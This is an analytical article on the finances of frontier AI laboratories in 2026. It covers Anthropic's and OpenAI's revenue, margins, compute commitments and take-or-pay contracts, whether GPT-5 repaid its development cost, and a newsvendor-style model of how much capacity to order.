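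Large companies move more slowly. Zonebourse cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic has 55% of business spending on pay-per-use models and Google 9%. On Ramp, 44.8% of businesses paid Anthropic in October, up from 16.6% a year earlier, and 40.6% paid OpenAI, the same share as in September and a year earlier. Ramp's figures count paying companies, not how much each one spends, so they would not show most of a surge like OpenAI's in September.

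### Anthropic's slower summer

Anthropic's growth before the summer came mainly from existing customers spending more. Its net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). This means that for every $100 a group of customers had spent a year earlier, the same group, including those who had cut back or left, was now spending about $900.

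Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about 12 times that of a year earlier. If the retention figure covers a similar period, customers the company already had a year earlier account for nearly three quarters of current revenue. That figure is a poor guide to the most recent months, though, because a customer whose spending rose ninefold by June and then stopped growing would still have a retention rate of 900% in September.

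Anthropic's growth did not depend on a few very large accounts. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, up from just over 950 a year earlier, and about 250 had brought in at least $10 million. Customers outside the top five provided 79% of revenue in the third quarter (roughly $13.4 billion), compared with 64% in the first (roughly $3.0 billion).

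Quarter-over-quarter sales growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Part of this is arithmetic, because the same dollar increase is a smaller percentage of a larger base. But the dollar increase also fell, from about $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) mainly blamed the models. He wrote that people disliked several versions of Opus, that Anthropic's handling of data retention put some customers off its Fable model, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Data in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* support his point about Fable. In its first month, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending. Ramp considered it the best model on the market at the time, but it cost about twice as much per token as OpenAI's flagship, and most businesses did not think the difference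 worth paying for.

Mowshowitz also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Kharazian rejected this explanation because Ramp's customers used more tokens in August and September. He attributed the slowdown in spending to falling prices. His evidence does not quite rule out a seasonal effect, since usage might have risen faster without the holidays. But a seasonal dip in usage would not explain why prices were falling at the same time.

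A shortage of compute may have slowed Anthropic's sales. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) quotes a statement in the company's filing that "customer demand exceeds available compute". Anthropic wrote that this had "consistently" been so, which would include the two quarters in which revenue more than doubled, so the shortage can explain the slowdown only if it got worse. Anthropic also cut prices in September, which a company with more demand than it can serve has little reason to do unless it fears losing customers for good. The compute shortage probably limited sales at busy times, but price competition looks like the more important cause.

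### Did GPT-6.2 cause the December miss?

OpenAI's sales stalled before GPT-6.2 came out, though the model probably made the miss worse. People familiar with the company's finances told the Journal that GPT-6.2 was "in large part" why sales had stalled, but it was on sale for only the last two weeks of November. To reach a $70 billion run rate by the end of December, OpenAI had to grow by about 12% a month from the end of September, which would have put it near $56 billion at the end of October. Ramp's customers increased their token spending on OpenAI's models by 2.1% in October. If other customers behaved similarly, OpenAI was already about $5 billion behind when GPT-6.2 came out.

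The Journal's sources could still be right. If OpenAI had expected most of the quarter's growth to follow the launch, as it had with GPT-6, a disappointing launch would account for most of the miss. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, so GPT-6.2 was the next chance for a surge. Nobody has published OpenAI's month-by-month plan, so this explanation remains a guess.

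Falling prices fit the timing better, because they were already holding back business spending in October. They are a weaker explanation for why consumers, who mostly pay a fixed monthly fee, also spent less than OpenAI had expected, according to the Journal. Competition is hard to separate from price, since the laboratories cut prices largely to win customers from each other. Neon came out too late to affect October's sales, but it may have taken some of the sales OpenAI had hoped for from GPT-6.2.

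The calendar may have played a small part, because businesses use AI mostly on working days. Freedom Bunker reported that Sunday's share of the week's tokens fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Thanksgiving fell on November 26, just before OpenAI measured its November usage. If OpenAI, like Anthropic, measures usage over 28 days, the November period had one fewer American working day than the September one, which would lower business usage by about 5%. A one-week period would have lost two of its five working days to the holiday. However, a sensible plan would have allowed for this.

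The target was also very ambitious. Infobae's *OpenAI esperaba llegar a 70.000 millones de dólares* (2026) points out that it required 40% growth in three months. If OpenAI had planned for 18% growth, as in the second quarter, its target run rate for the end of November would have been about $56 billion, and the actual $50 billion would have been 10% short instead of nearly 20%. So about half of the miss came from an ambitious plan and half from a stall in sales. OpenAI made the forecast just after a quarter in which a popular new model and an 80% price cut had lifted its sales.

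## What does a frontier model cost, and can its sales repay it?

A disappointing launch can hurt a laboratory badly, because the laboratory spends billions of dollars on a model before any customer pays for it. Whether sales repay that money depends on what share of revenue is left after the cost of serving customers, and on how long the model sells before a better one replaces it.

### Costs before and after launch

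Before launching a model, a laboratory pays for researchers, training data, and compute for experiments and the final training run. Some of the experiments fail or end up helping a different model. After launch, it pays for inference, sales and marketing, customer support and the fees that cloud partners keep. It has often committed to part of the inference bill in advance, because it signs contracts for capacity before it knows how much it will sell.

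*Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026), by Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho of the research institute Epoch AI, estimates what OpenAI spent in 2025. The last two rows of the table extend its method to the full year.

| OpenAI's costs in 2025 | Estimate | Before or after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for experiments and training runs | $8.3 billion | Before |
| Research staff, including pay in shares | $4.6 billion | Before |
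| Training data | $1 billion | Before |
| Other research costs | $1 billion | Before |
| Inference | $8.8 billion | After |
| Other staff, including pay in shares | about $3 billion | Mostly after |
| Sales, marketing, legal and offices | about $1.5 billion | Mostly after |

Epoch estimates OpenAI's costs for the year at about $28 billion, more than half of it for developing models. Adding the roughly 20% of revenue that OpenAI reportedly gives Microsoft brings the total to about $31 billion. The writer Ed Zitron later published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's costs for the year were $34 billion, nearly half of which it paid to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. The Epoch estimate looks about 10% too low, which is close for a figure assembled from press reports.

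Neither this estimate nor Tom's Hardware's reading of Anthropic's prospectus separates the final training run from the experiments, so the often-quoted "cost of training" usually covers only part of the cost of developing a model.

Most software costs almost nothing to provide to one more user, but every token an AI model produces uses computing power and electricity, as Caijing's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026) points out. Software companies typically have gross margins of 60% to 80%, while OpenAI's was 33% in 2025.

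### Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts

An adjusted operating result leaves out some costs, usually share-based pay. The table gives adjusted and unadjusted results where they are public. The adjusted dollar figures for single quarters are each company's margin multiplied by its revenue.

| | Revenue | Operating result | Adjusted operating result | Adjusted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | -$2.1 billion | Loss | Far below -13% |
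| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | -$0.7 billion | $1.6 billion | 10% |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $1.0 billion | $2.2 billion | 19% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | -$0.6 billion | $2.5 billion | 15% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | -$20.9 billion | Not public | Not public |
| OpenAI, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | Not public | -$10.1 billion | -150% |
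| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | Not public | -$10.9 billion | -109% |

Anthropic booked $4.6 billion of revenue in all of 2025 and three and a half times as much in the first half of 2026. As a share of revenue, its compute and infrastructure costs fell from 201% in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later, according to figures in Hindustan Times. It made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026.

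Anthropic's sales grew much faster than its compute bill. It earned 40 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic links this to buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its costs did not rise when demand surged.

In the third quarter, Anthropic needed more computing capacity than it had ordered. According to the research firm Sacra, it bought about $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices, and its total compute bill rose more than 75% from the previous quarter, to $9.9 billion. Revenue grew 47%, so revenue per dollar of compute spending fell to $1.72.

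Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million for the quarter includes about $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The fall in its adjusted margin from 19% to 15% is a better measure of how much the expensive compute hurt profitability.

OpenAI's margin improved from -150% in the second quarter to -109% in the third, but its loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, the Wall Street Journal's Berber Jin reported from investor documents. Adding the loss to revenue gives adjusted costs of $16.8 billion in the second quarter and $20.9 billion in the third. OpenAI added about $3.3 billion of revenue and $4.1 billion of costs, while Anthropic, on the same basis, added $5.4 billion of revenue and about $5 billion of costs. OpenAI's margin improved because its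 sales grew faster in percentage terms than its costs, but each extra dollar of sales still came with about $1.24 of extra spending.

### Pay in shares, partner fees and free users

News reports often compare Anthropic's third-quarter loss of $567 million with OpenAI's loss of $10.9 billion, but Anthropic's figure includes share-based pay and the donation charges, while OpenAI's is adjusted. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) describes what Anthropic excludes from its adjusted results. On that basis, Anthropic made a profit of about $2.5 billion in the quarter, which widens the gap between the companies from about $10 billion to over $13 billion. OpenAI's list of exclusions is not public, so even this comparison may be off by a billion or two.

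Pay in shares is too large to ignore. Sevilla and colleagues put OpenAI's share awards at $6 billion in 2025, about four times the salaries and benefits implied by their assumptions. The awards use no cash, but they dilute existing shareholders, and staff would presumably want higher salaries without them.

Without the $6 billion of pay in shares, OpenAI's 2025 operating loss would have been about $15 billion, or 114% of revenue, which gives a rough comparison for its 2026 quarters. If OpenAI's adjusted margin excludes only pay in shares, the third-quarter figure of -109% was hardly better than the 2025 average, and the second quarter was unusually bad.

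Whether revenue is counted gross or net matters less here, because the profit in dollars stays the same. Deducting partner fees and marketing at their first-half rate would put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at about $13.8 billion and its adjusted margin at about 18%.

Gross margin depends heavily on whether it includes the cost of serving free users. OpenAI spent over $8 billion on inference in 2025, of which about $4.5 billion was for paying users, according to a report by The Information that Sevilla and colleagues cite. Its gross margin is 33% counting all inference and about 66% counting only inference for paying users. OpenAI can count free users as a marketing expense, and it now earns some money from them through advertising. It projected revenue of $2 per free user in 2026.

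Anthropic has far fewer free users to pay for. Tom's Hardware estimated that in the first half of 2026 it kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and that free access cost at most another $640 million. Including free access lowers the margin to about 81%, and also subtracting partner fees from revenue lowers it to about 77%. That is still far above OpenAI's 33%, although the two figures cover different periods. In late 2025, Anthropic itself expected a margin of only about 40%.

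The 85% also depends on how Anthropic divides its compute bill between serving customers, research and training, which it does not disclose. It runs all its compute as one pool, and counting more of that pool as serving would lower its gross margin and its research costs by the same amount. Total compute spending does not depend on this split. It was 57% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, a period for which ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts revenue at $33.2 billion.

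### Zhipu and MiniMax

Two smaller Chinese developers, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and MiniMax, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and now publish results. MiniMax (2026) labels its half-year figures unaudited. Zhipu's half-year figures come from The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*, Caijing and Huxiu's *国产大模型双雄，狭路相逢智谱胜？* (2026).

| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
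|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 954 million yuan (about $142 million) | $117 million |
| Growth from a year earlier | 400% | 283% |
| Gross margin | 26.4%, down from 50.0% | 17.9%, up from 12.1% |
| Adjusted net loss | 1.96 billion yuan (about $290 million) | $293 million |
| Adjusted loss per dollar of revenue | $2.06 | $2.51 |

Both companies lost about twice as much per dollar of sales as OpenAI. Zhipu spent 2.1 billion yuan (about $310 million) on research and development, and its gross profit of about 250 million yuan covered roughly an eighth of that. Its research budget was much smaller than Anthropic's, but it also had far less revenue to cover it.

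Zhipu's gross margin fell because its revenue shifted to cloud services, which have lower margins. Installing models on customers' own servers brought in 85% of its revenue in the first half of 2025. A year later, 86.5% came from cloud services, which customers mostly pay for by the token. MiniMax's margin was higher than a year earlier, but Huxiu notes that it was down from 33.7% in the second half of 2025. Rivals such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot were cutting prices at the time.

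Anthropic made similar sales and its margin rose, so charging by the token does not by itself make a laboratory unprofitable. Anthropic could charge more because it had one of the strongest models and more demand than it could serve.

Zhipu also fell about 30% short of analysts' average forecast for its first-half sales, according to the Singapore newspaper 联合早报's *中国AI企业智谱上半年营收逊于预期 亏损局面仍在持续*. A J.P. Morgan research note put analysts' full-year sales forecast at 5 billion yuan, which would require Zhipu to sell more than four times as much in the second half as in the first. The note also forecast that Zhipu would make an adjusted profit by 2028.

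### Can every model make money while the company loses it?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued on the podcast Cheeky Pint in 2025 that a laboratory can lose money every year even if each of its models is profitable. Anthropic's run rate was then about $5 billion. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes Amodei's example of a model that costs $100 million to train in 2023 and brings in $200 million in 2024.

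Amodei gave fuller numbers in early 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). In his hypothetical, a model that cost $1 billion to train last year brings in $4 billion this year and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes a $2 billion profit over its life. The laboratory also spends $10 billion this year training the next model. "Each model makes money, but the company loses money," he said. The company's loss for the year is $7 billion, which excludes the $1 billion it spent training the current model the year before.

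In this example, the model pays for itself because its gross profit ($3 billion) is more than its development cost ($1 billion). The company as a whole makes a profit only if that $3 billion is more than the cost of the next model. It would break even if the next model cost three times as much as the last one, but it loses money because the next one costs ten times as much.

Patel objected that a laboratory cannot skip the next model. If it stopped training, he said, it would make a profit for about two months and then lose its margins, because it would no longer have the best model. Dubach similarly argues that open-source models would catch up and do the same work for much less.

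This seems to me the weak spot in Amodei's argument, because it changes what the $10 billion is for.

If a laboratory has to spend $2 billion on a new model just to keep its current customers, that money is a running cost, and the $2 billion profit in his example disappears. Only the other $8 billion is an investment in growth. Laboratories do not publish how much of their development spending goes to each purpose, and they may not know.

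Amodei replied that training will eventually reach the largest scale the economy can pay for, after which each new model will cost roughly as much to train as the one before. He also expects only three or four large laboratories to survive, few enough to keep prices above costs, as in cloud computing. Patel pointed out that three laboratories already led the market and none made a profit. Amodei blamed this on the rapid growth in training costs. He added that Anthropic could be profitable as early as 2026 if revenue grew fast enough. The company's second-quarter operating profit fits that forecast but covers only three months.

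Price competition has hurt Anthropic less than the objection suggests. Nolan reported that price cuts and discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 3.5% of third-quarter sales. Because the cuts came late in the quarter, their full effect will be larger.

Anthropic's accounts support Amodei's claim for 2026 but not for when he first made it. In the first half of 2025, the company kept 12 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. At that margin, a model that cost $100 million and brought in $200 million would have returned $24 million. In the first half of 2026, the company kept 66 cents of each dollar after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, or about $10.8 billion. It spent at least $5.9 billion in the same period on compute for training, research and internal use. It had spent less than that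 in the earlier months when it developed most of the models then on sale. Those models probably repaid their development costs, even with researchers' pay included.

### GPT-5's four months

Sevilla and colleagues tested the claim on GPT-5. OpenAI's finances are public only for the company as a whole, so they counted all of its sales from the release of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, to the release of GPT-5.2 on December 11.

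They estimated revenue of $6 billion and inference costs of $4 billion for that period, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion. Staff cost another $1 billion, sales and marketing $0.5 billion, and legal and office expenses $0.2 billion. After these expenses, OpenAI roughly broke even on running its models, before paying Microsoft's share of about $1.2 billion.

The estimate of GPT-5's development cost covers OpenAI's research spending from the release of its earlier model o3 in April to that of GPT-5 in August. This was about $5 billion, so GPT-5 had earned back about 40% of its cost when its successor arrived.

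The April starting date is the most debatable choice. Earlier reasoning models such as o1 probably contributed to GPT-5, and counting them would raise its cost. Some of the $5 billion probably also helped later models, and excluding that part would lower GPT-5's cost. GPT-5 would have repaid its cost only if less than half of the spending in those four months went toward it, which seems unlikely for OpenAI's main release of the year. The gross margin matters less. Even at 45%, the top of the range the researchers considered plausible, the gross profit would have been $2.7 billion.

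Epoch AI also ran the estimate with GPT-5.2 and its sales up to February 2026 included. Gross profit rose to about $4 billion and development costs to over $7 billion, and Epoch AI thought the group of models might break even with three more months of sales. Epoch AI does business with both OpenAI and Anthropic. In March 2026, after feedback from people familiar with the matter, it revised the estimates, raising its figure for inference costs.

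Part of GPT-5's problem was its short life. At a gross profit of about $0.5 billion a month, it needed ten months to repay $5 billion but had only four. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. New models have since come out even faster, and OpenAI replaced GPT-6 with GPT-6.2 within eleven weeks. These short lives make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because a laboratory's new model usually keeps the old one's customers and reuses some of its research.

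Margin also affected whether GPT-5 could repay its cost. If OpenAI had kept 66 cents of each dollar of sales, as Anthropic did in early 2026, the model would have repaid its cost in a little over five months.

### A model that sells for five months

Even a model that pays for itself can leave little room for error. In an invented example, a laboratory spends $5 billion developing a model that brings in $2 billion a month for five months. The laboratory has already paid for inference capacity at $0.9 billion a month, so it has $0.5 billion left after both costs.

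| | Sales | Inference | Development | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | $10 billion | $4.5 billion | $5 billion | $0.5 billion profit |
| Sales 20% lower | $8 billion | $4.5 billion | $5 billion | $1.5 billion loss |
| Sales 20% lower, unused capacity handed back | $8 billion | $3.6 billion | $5 billion | $0.6 billion loss |
| As planned, but the model sells for six months | $12 billion | $5.4 billion | $5 billion | $1.6 billion profit |

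In the planned case, the model takes four and a half months to break even and makes its entire profit in the last two weeks. A 5% shortfall in sales would eliminate that profit. One more month on the market adds $1.1 billion, more than twice the planned profit, so a rival's early release can reduce profit as much as weak demand can.

The example also leaves out staff, marketing and offices, which cost OpenAI about $1.7 billion during GPT-5's four months. With costs like those, the laboratory would lose money even if it met its sales target.

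When sales fall 20% short, $0.9 billion of the $1.5 billion loss comes from capacity that the laboratory has paid for but customers do not use. The laboratory can use those chips for research, as Amodei described to Patel, and the next model may be better or arrive sooner, but that would not help pay this year's bills.

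## Why is computing capacity bought years ahead, and what does a wrong forecast cost?

A laboratory orders chips long before it knows how much it will sell, so it can end up paying for chips its customers do not use. Since Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, most of the capacity it used in the third quarter of 2026 must date from orders it placed in the first nine months of 2025, when its revenue was at most about $1.4 billion a quarter. By the time those chips were running, its revenue was $17.0 billion a quarter.

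### Chips, power and buildings

In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal to use up to one million TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, and expected it to add more than a gigawatt of computing power by the end of 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google*. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported that Anthropic told investors that plants elsewhere might not reduce this dependence much in the foreseeable future, and that it competes for compute with far richer companies. A laboratory that waits for customers before buying capacity may find that a rival has already taken it.

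Power and buildings can take longer to obtain than chips. Cape Fear Advisors cites a 20-year lease in Kentucky, disclosed in July 2026, under which the data-center company TeraWulf will deliver about 401 megawatts in stages across 2027 and 2028. Permits, lawsuits and equipment shortages can all delay a connection to the grid. In June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centers, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

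Suppliers also need long contracts, because they or their backers borrow to buy the equipment. In a $63 billion deal in October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy chips and networking equipment from the chipmaker Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. Lenders are more willing to finance a deal this large if the customer cannot easily cancel its contract.

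### What Anthropic has signed

Many of Anthropic's computing contracts are "take-or-pay", which means it owes a minimum amount whether or not it uses the capacity. If it promised a supplier $10 billion and used only $7 billion worth, it would still owe the other $3 billion. In a draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September, the company wrote, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

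The table compares that draft with the public filing of October 26. Tom's Hardware compiled the October amounts and terms. SpaceXAI is the AI unit of Elon Musk's SpaceX, and Nscale and Lambda rent out AI chips.

| Supplier | September draft | October filing | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only on a default |
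| Google | $111.1 billion | $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| SpaceXAI | $84.5 billion | $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |
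| Nscale | Not listed | $44.6 billion | 2033 | Only for a serious breach or missed targets |
| Lambda | Not listed | $41.3 billion | 2034 | $34.9 billion lapses if Lambda cannot lease the site in time |
| AMD | $20 billion | $20 billion | Not stated | Only if AMD seriously breaches the contract |
| Total | $518 billion | $657 billion | | |

The September total is the $518 billion that Reuters reported. Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for 80% of it, the same percentage that Anthropic described as non-cancelable or payable regardless of usage.

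By late October, new and larger deals had raised the total to $657 billion. Anthropic also expected to take another $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity from 2028 to 2031. Adding the higher estimate gives the $807 billion that The Indian Express attributed to The New York Times. That figure combines firm minimums with spending that may never happen.

Anthropic left its own total commitments blank until November 2, when an amended filing put them at $895.4 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), the total covers purchase agreements and leases, including leases that have not started. It excludes compute deals without a fixed price, which Anthropic estimated at another $150 billion to $175 billion. These deals include the later TPU deliveries and probably the AMD order.

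The figure to compare with $807 billion is therefore between $1,045 billion and $1,070 billion. About $250 billion of the increase must come from deals that the table leaves out. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, mentions an Oracle contract worth more than $100 billion. Some of the rest is probably data-center leases like the one in Kentucky, since the total includes payments as late as 2045. On November 10 Anthropic raised its total again, to $900.9 billion.

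About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is not firm, because Anthropic can still cancel some of the deals and others depend on conditions such as financing, buildings or regulatory approval, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The SpaceXAI contract and the conditional part of Lambda's would account for $155 billion of that. The other $680 billion or so would be hard for Anthropic to get out of.

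Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to help it pay the rent on its chips, and the loan becomes more expensive if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. The interest rate would rise from 9% to 13%, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount, the higher rate would cost it another $1.7 billion a year. The loan is in notes that can convert into shares, and missing the conditions would also let them convert at 85% of the market price. Each $85 of debt would then buy shares worth $100, at the expense of other shareholders.

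### Commitments against revenue and cash

OpenAI's commitments are less well documented. In April 2026 The Decoder put them at roughly $600 billion, mostly from deals Altman made the year before. In December The Wall Street Journal put them at around $750 billion by the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times. Neither report lists the contracts or says how many OpenAI can cancel. Partners may also pay for some of the capacity. For example, OpenAI expects to share the costs of its $500 billion Stargate data-center plan with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX.

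The table compares both companies' commitments with four times their third-quarter revenue and with their cash at the end of September. OpenAI said only that it had more than $130 billion "on its balance sheet", which presumably means cash and investments.

| | Anthropic, all years | Anthropic, due by the end of 2030 | OpenAI, due by the end of the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments | $895 billion | $448 billion | About $750 billion |
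| Compared with annualized revenue | 13 times | 7 times | 19 times |
| Compared with cash | 7 times | 3 times | Just under 6 times |

The last two columns cover about the same years, so they make the fairer comparison. Part of the difference comes from how OpenAI counts revenue. If it reported sales on a gross basis, as Anthropic does, its commitments would be about 13 times its revenue, still nearly twice Anthropic's ratio.

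Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That is slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace, although Anthropic has enough cash to cover it. It also expected its November share sale to raise about $84.6 billion after fees.

Anthropic's later compute commitments are harder to cover, averaging about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. To keep compute at 58% of revenue, as in the third quarter, it would need sales of about $200 billion a year, three times the current pace.

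Few of Anthropic's customers have made comparable promises. At the end of June, the company had about $10.8 billion in contracted sales still to deliver, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). It has been offering businesses lower token prices in return for multi-year minimum payments, which shifts some of the risk to them.

### How much should a laboratory order?

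A laboratory loses money if it orders too little computing capacity or too much, so it has to weigh one risk against the other. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many will sell.

Suppose a unit of capacity costs 1 and brings in 2.5 if customers use it. The laboratory forgoes a profit of 1.5 on each unit it could have sold but didn't order, and loses 1 on each unit it orders but can't sell.

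Let *p* be the chance that customers will use one more unit. Ordering that unit gains 1.5 × *p* on average and loses 1 × (1 − *p*). It is worth ordering as long as the gain is larger, which is true whenever *p* is above 40%. The laboratory should therefore stop when there is a 40% chance that demand exceeds its order, or equivalently a 60% chance that the order covers demand:

1.5 / (1.5 + 1) = 60%

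To turn this into an order, suppose demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 300 units. The best order is then 220 units, slightly above the average demand of 200, because a missed sale costs more than an idle chip.

If the laboratory can resell spare capacity at half price, it loses only 0.5 on each unused unit. The best order is then 250 units, which covers demand with probability 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.5) = 75%.

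The risk of bankruptcy, by contrast, lowers the best order. Suppose the laboratory must also spend 150 on staff and other costs, and has 100 in cash. If demand were only 100 units, its revenue would be 250. Together with its cash, that would cover its other costs and at most 200 units of capacity. Ordering 220 units instead of 200 would raise its average profit by only 2.5 but create a 4% chance of bankruptcy. The best order therefore falls to 200, unless the owners value the company's future at less than about 18 months of profit.

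| Situation | Best order | Chance that it covers demand | Average profit after compute costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity is worthless | 220 | 60% | 240 |
| Spare capacity resells at half price | 250 | 75% | 263 |
| Spare capacity is worthless and a large over-order causes bankruptcy | 200 | 50% | 238 |
| The laboratory can buy extra capacity late, at a price of 1.5 | 167 | 33% | 267 |

In the last row, the laboratory orders cautiously and buys more at short notice if it has to. Ordering too little then loses only 0.5 per unit, because the laboratory still makes the sale. This works only if someone has capacity to sell at the time.

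In this example, when spare capacity is worthless, average profit varies by less than 3% for orders between 200 and 250 units. Larger mistakes cost much more. A laboratory that orders only 100 units never loses money but earns 150 on average instead of 240. One that orders 300 earns 200 on average but goes bankrupt in a fifth of cases.

The 2.5 is close to Anthropic's ratio in the second quarter of 2026, when each dollar of compute brought in $2.08 of revenue. At that rate the best order covers demand 52% of the time, and at the third quarter's $1.72 only 42%. But those ratios count all of Anthropic's compute spending, most of which goes to research and training. Each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of the year brought in about $6.80, or $5.50 after partner fees and marketing. If an extra chip would only serve customers, the same formula gives 82%, using the $5.50.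 Which percentage applies depends on whether the laboratory would also have to expand its research to win the extra sales.

### Can spare capacity be resold?

The case for ordering generously is that compute is scarce, so a laboratory with too much can rent some of it out. SpaceX, which has its own AI models to train, agreed in May 2026 to rent Anthropic part of the capacity at its Colossus data centers for $1.25 billion a month, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). The original deal was worth nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October it had grown to as much as $120.5 billion.

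Anthropic's own forecast supports this case. The company told investors that demand for advanced AI would probably exceed supply and that compute availability would be the main limit.

A laboratory can resell spare computing capacity more easily if its customers have moved to a rival, because the rival probably needs more chips. If demand falls short of forecasts across the industry, several laboratories will have spare chips at once and few buyers will want them, so the resale price is likely to be lowest when a laboratory most needs the money.

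If the laboratory in the example could resell unused capacity at half price half of the time and otherwise got nothing for it, its best order would cover demand 67% of the time. But it could still go bankrupt when it found no buyers, so ordering only 200 units would be safer.

TPUs are riskier to lease to someone else than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them, according to Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA. The terms of the $63 billion financing suggest that lenders have similar doubts. If Anthropic fails to meet its lease obligations and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the amount still outstanding, Broadcom has to pay the difference, which could cost it about $43 billion.

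Anthropic's SpaceXAI contract is the easiest for it to leave, and the Nvidia chips it covers would also be the easiest to rent to others. Its largest TPU contracts are the hardest to cancel and probably the hardest to resell. Being able to leave the SpaceXAI deal gives Anthropic significant flexibility because the contract costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, or $37 billion a year. However, SpaceXAI can also cancel on 90 days' notice, and might do so if it needed the chips for its own models.

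### Anthropic ordered too little

Anthropic ran short of compute in the third quarter of 2026 and had to buy $5 billion of capacity at short notice. It has not said how much extra this cost. If the price was 50% higher than under its long-term contracts, it paid about $1.7 billion more than if it had ordered early, roughly three times its operating loss for the quarter. Any sales it turned away or customers it lost because of the shortage would add to the cost.

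Anthropic's 2025 orders were not necessarily a mistake. In the example, even the best order leaves the laboratory short in 40% to 50% of cases, and in 67% if it can buy more later. Anthropic ended 2025 with $20.3 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), and had already promised suppliers about $55 billion. If it had ordered enough for the demand that eventually came, and demand had instead fallen short, it might not have been able to pay.

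Amodei defended this caution to a reporter in late 2025, saying, "I think I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He explained that revenue puts a company in the black and a data center puts it in the red.

Anthropic's purchase commitments have since grown nearly sixfold, to about $314 billion by the third quarter of 2026, according to Deutscher. That figure excludes the Broadcom equipment leases. Anthropic's cash grew slightly faster, so the ratio of these commitments to cash fell from about 2.7 at the end of 2025 to 2.4 in September.

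Anthropic now risks having ordered too much computing capacity. It signed many of its compute contracts while its sales were surging, but its growth has since slowed, and much of the capacity will arrive in 2027 or later. Its five largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic has warned that its margins could shrink if new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it.

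### Has OpenAI ordered too much?

Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told colleagues she was worried that OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if its revenue did not grow fast enough, according to Quartz's summary of The Wall Street Journal's April report.

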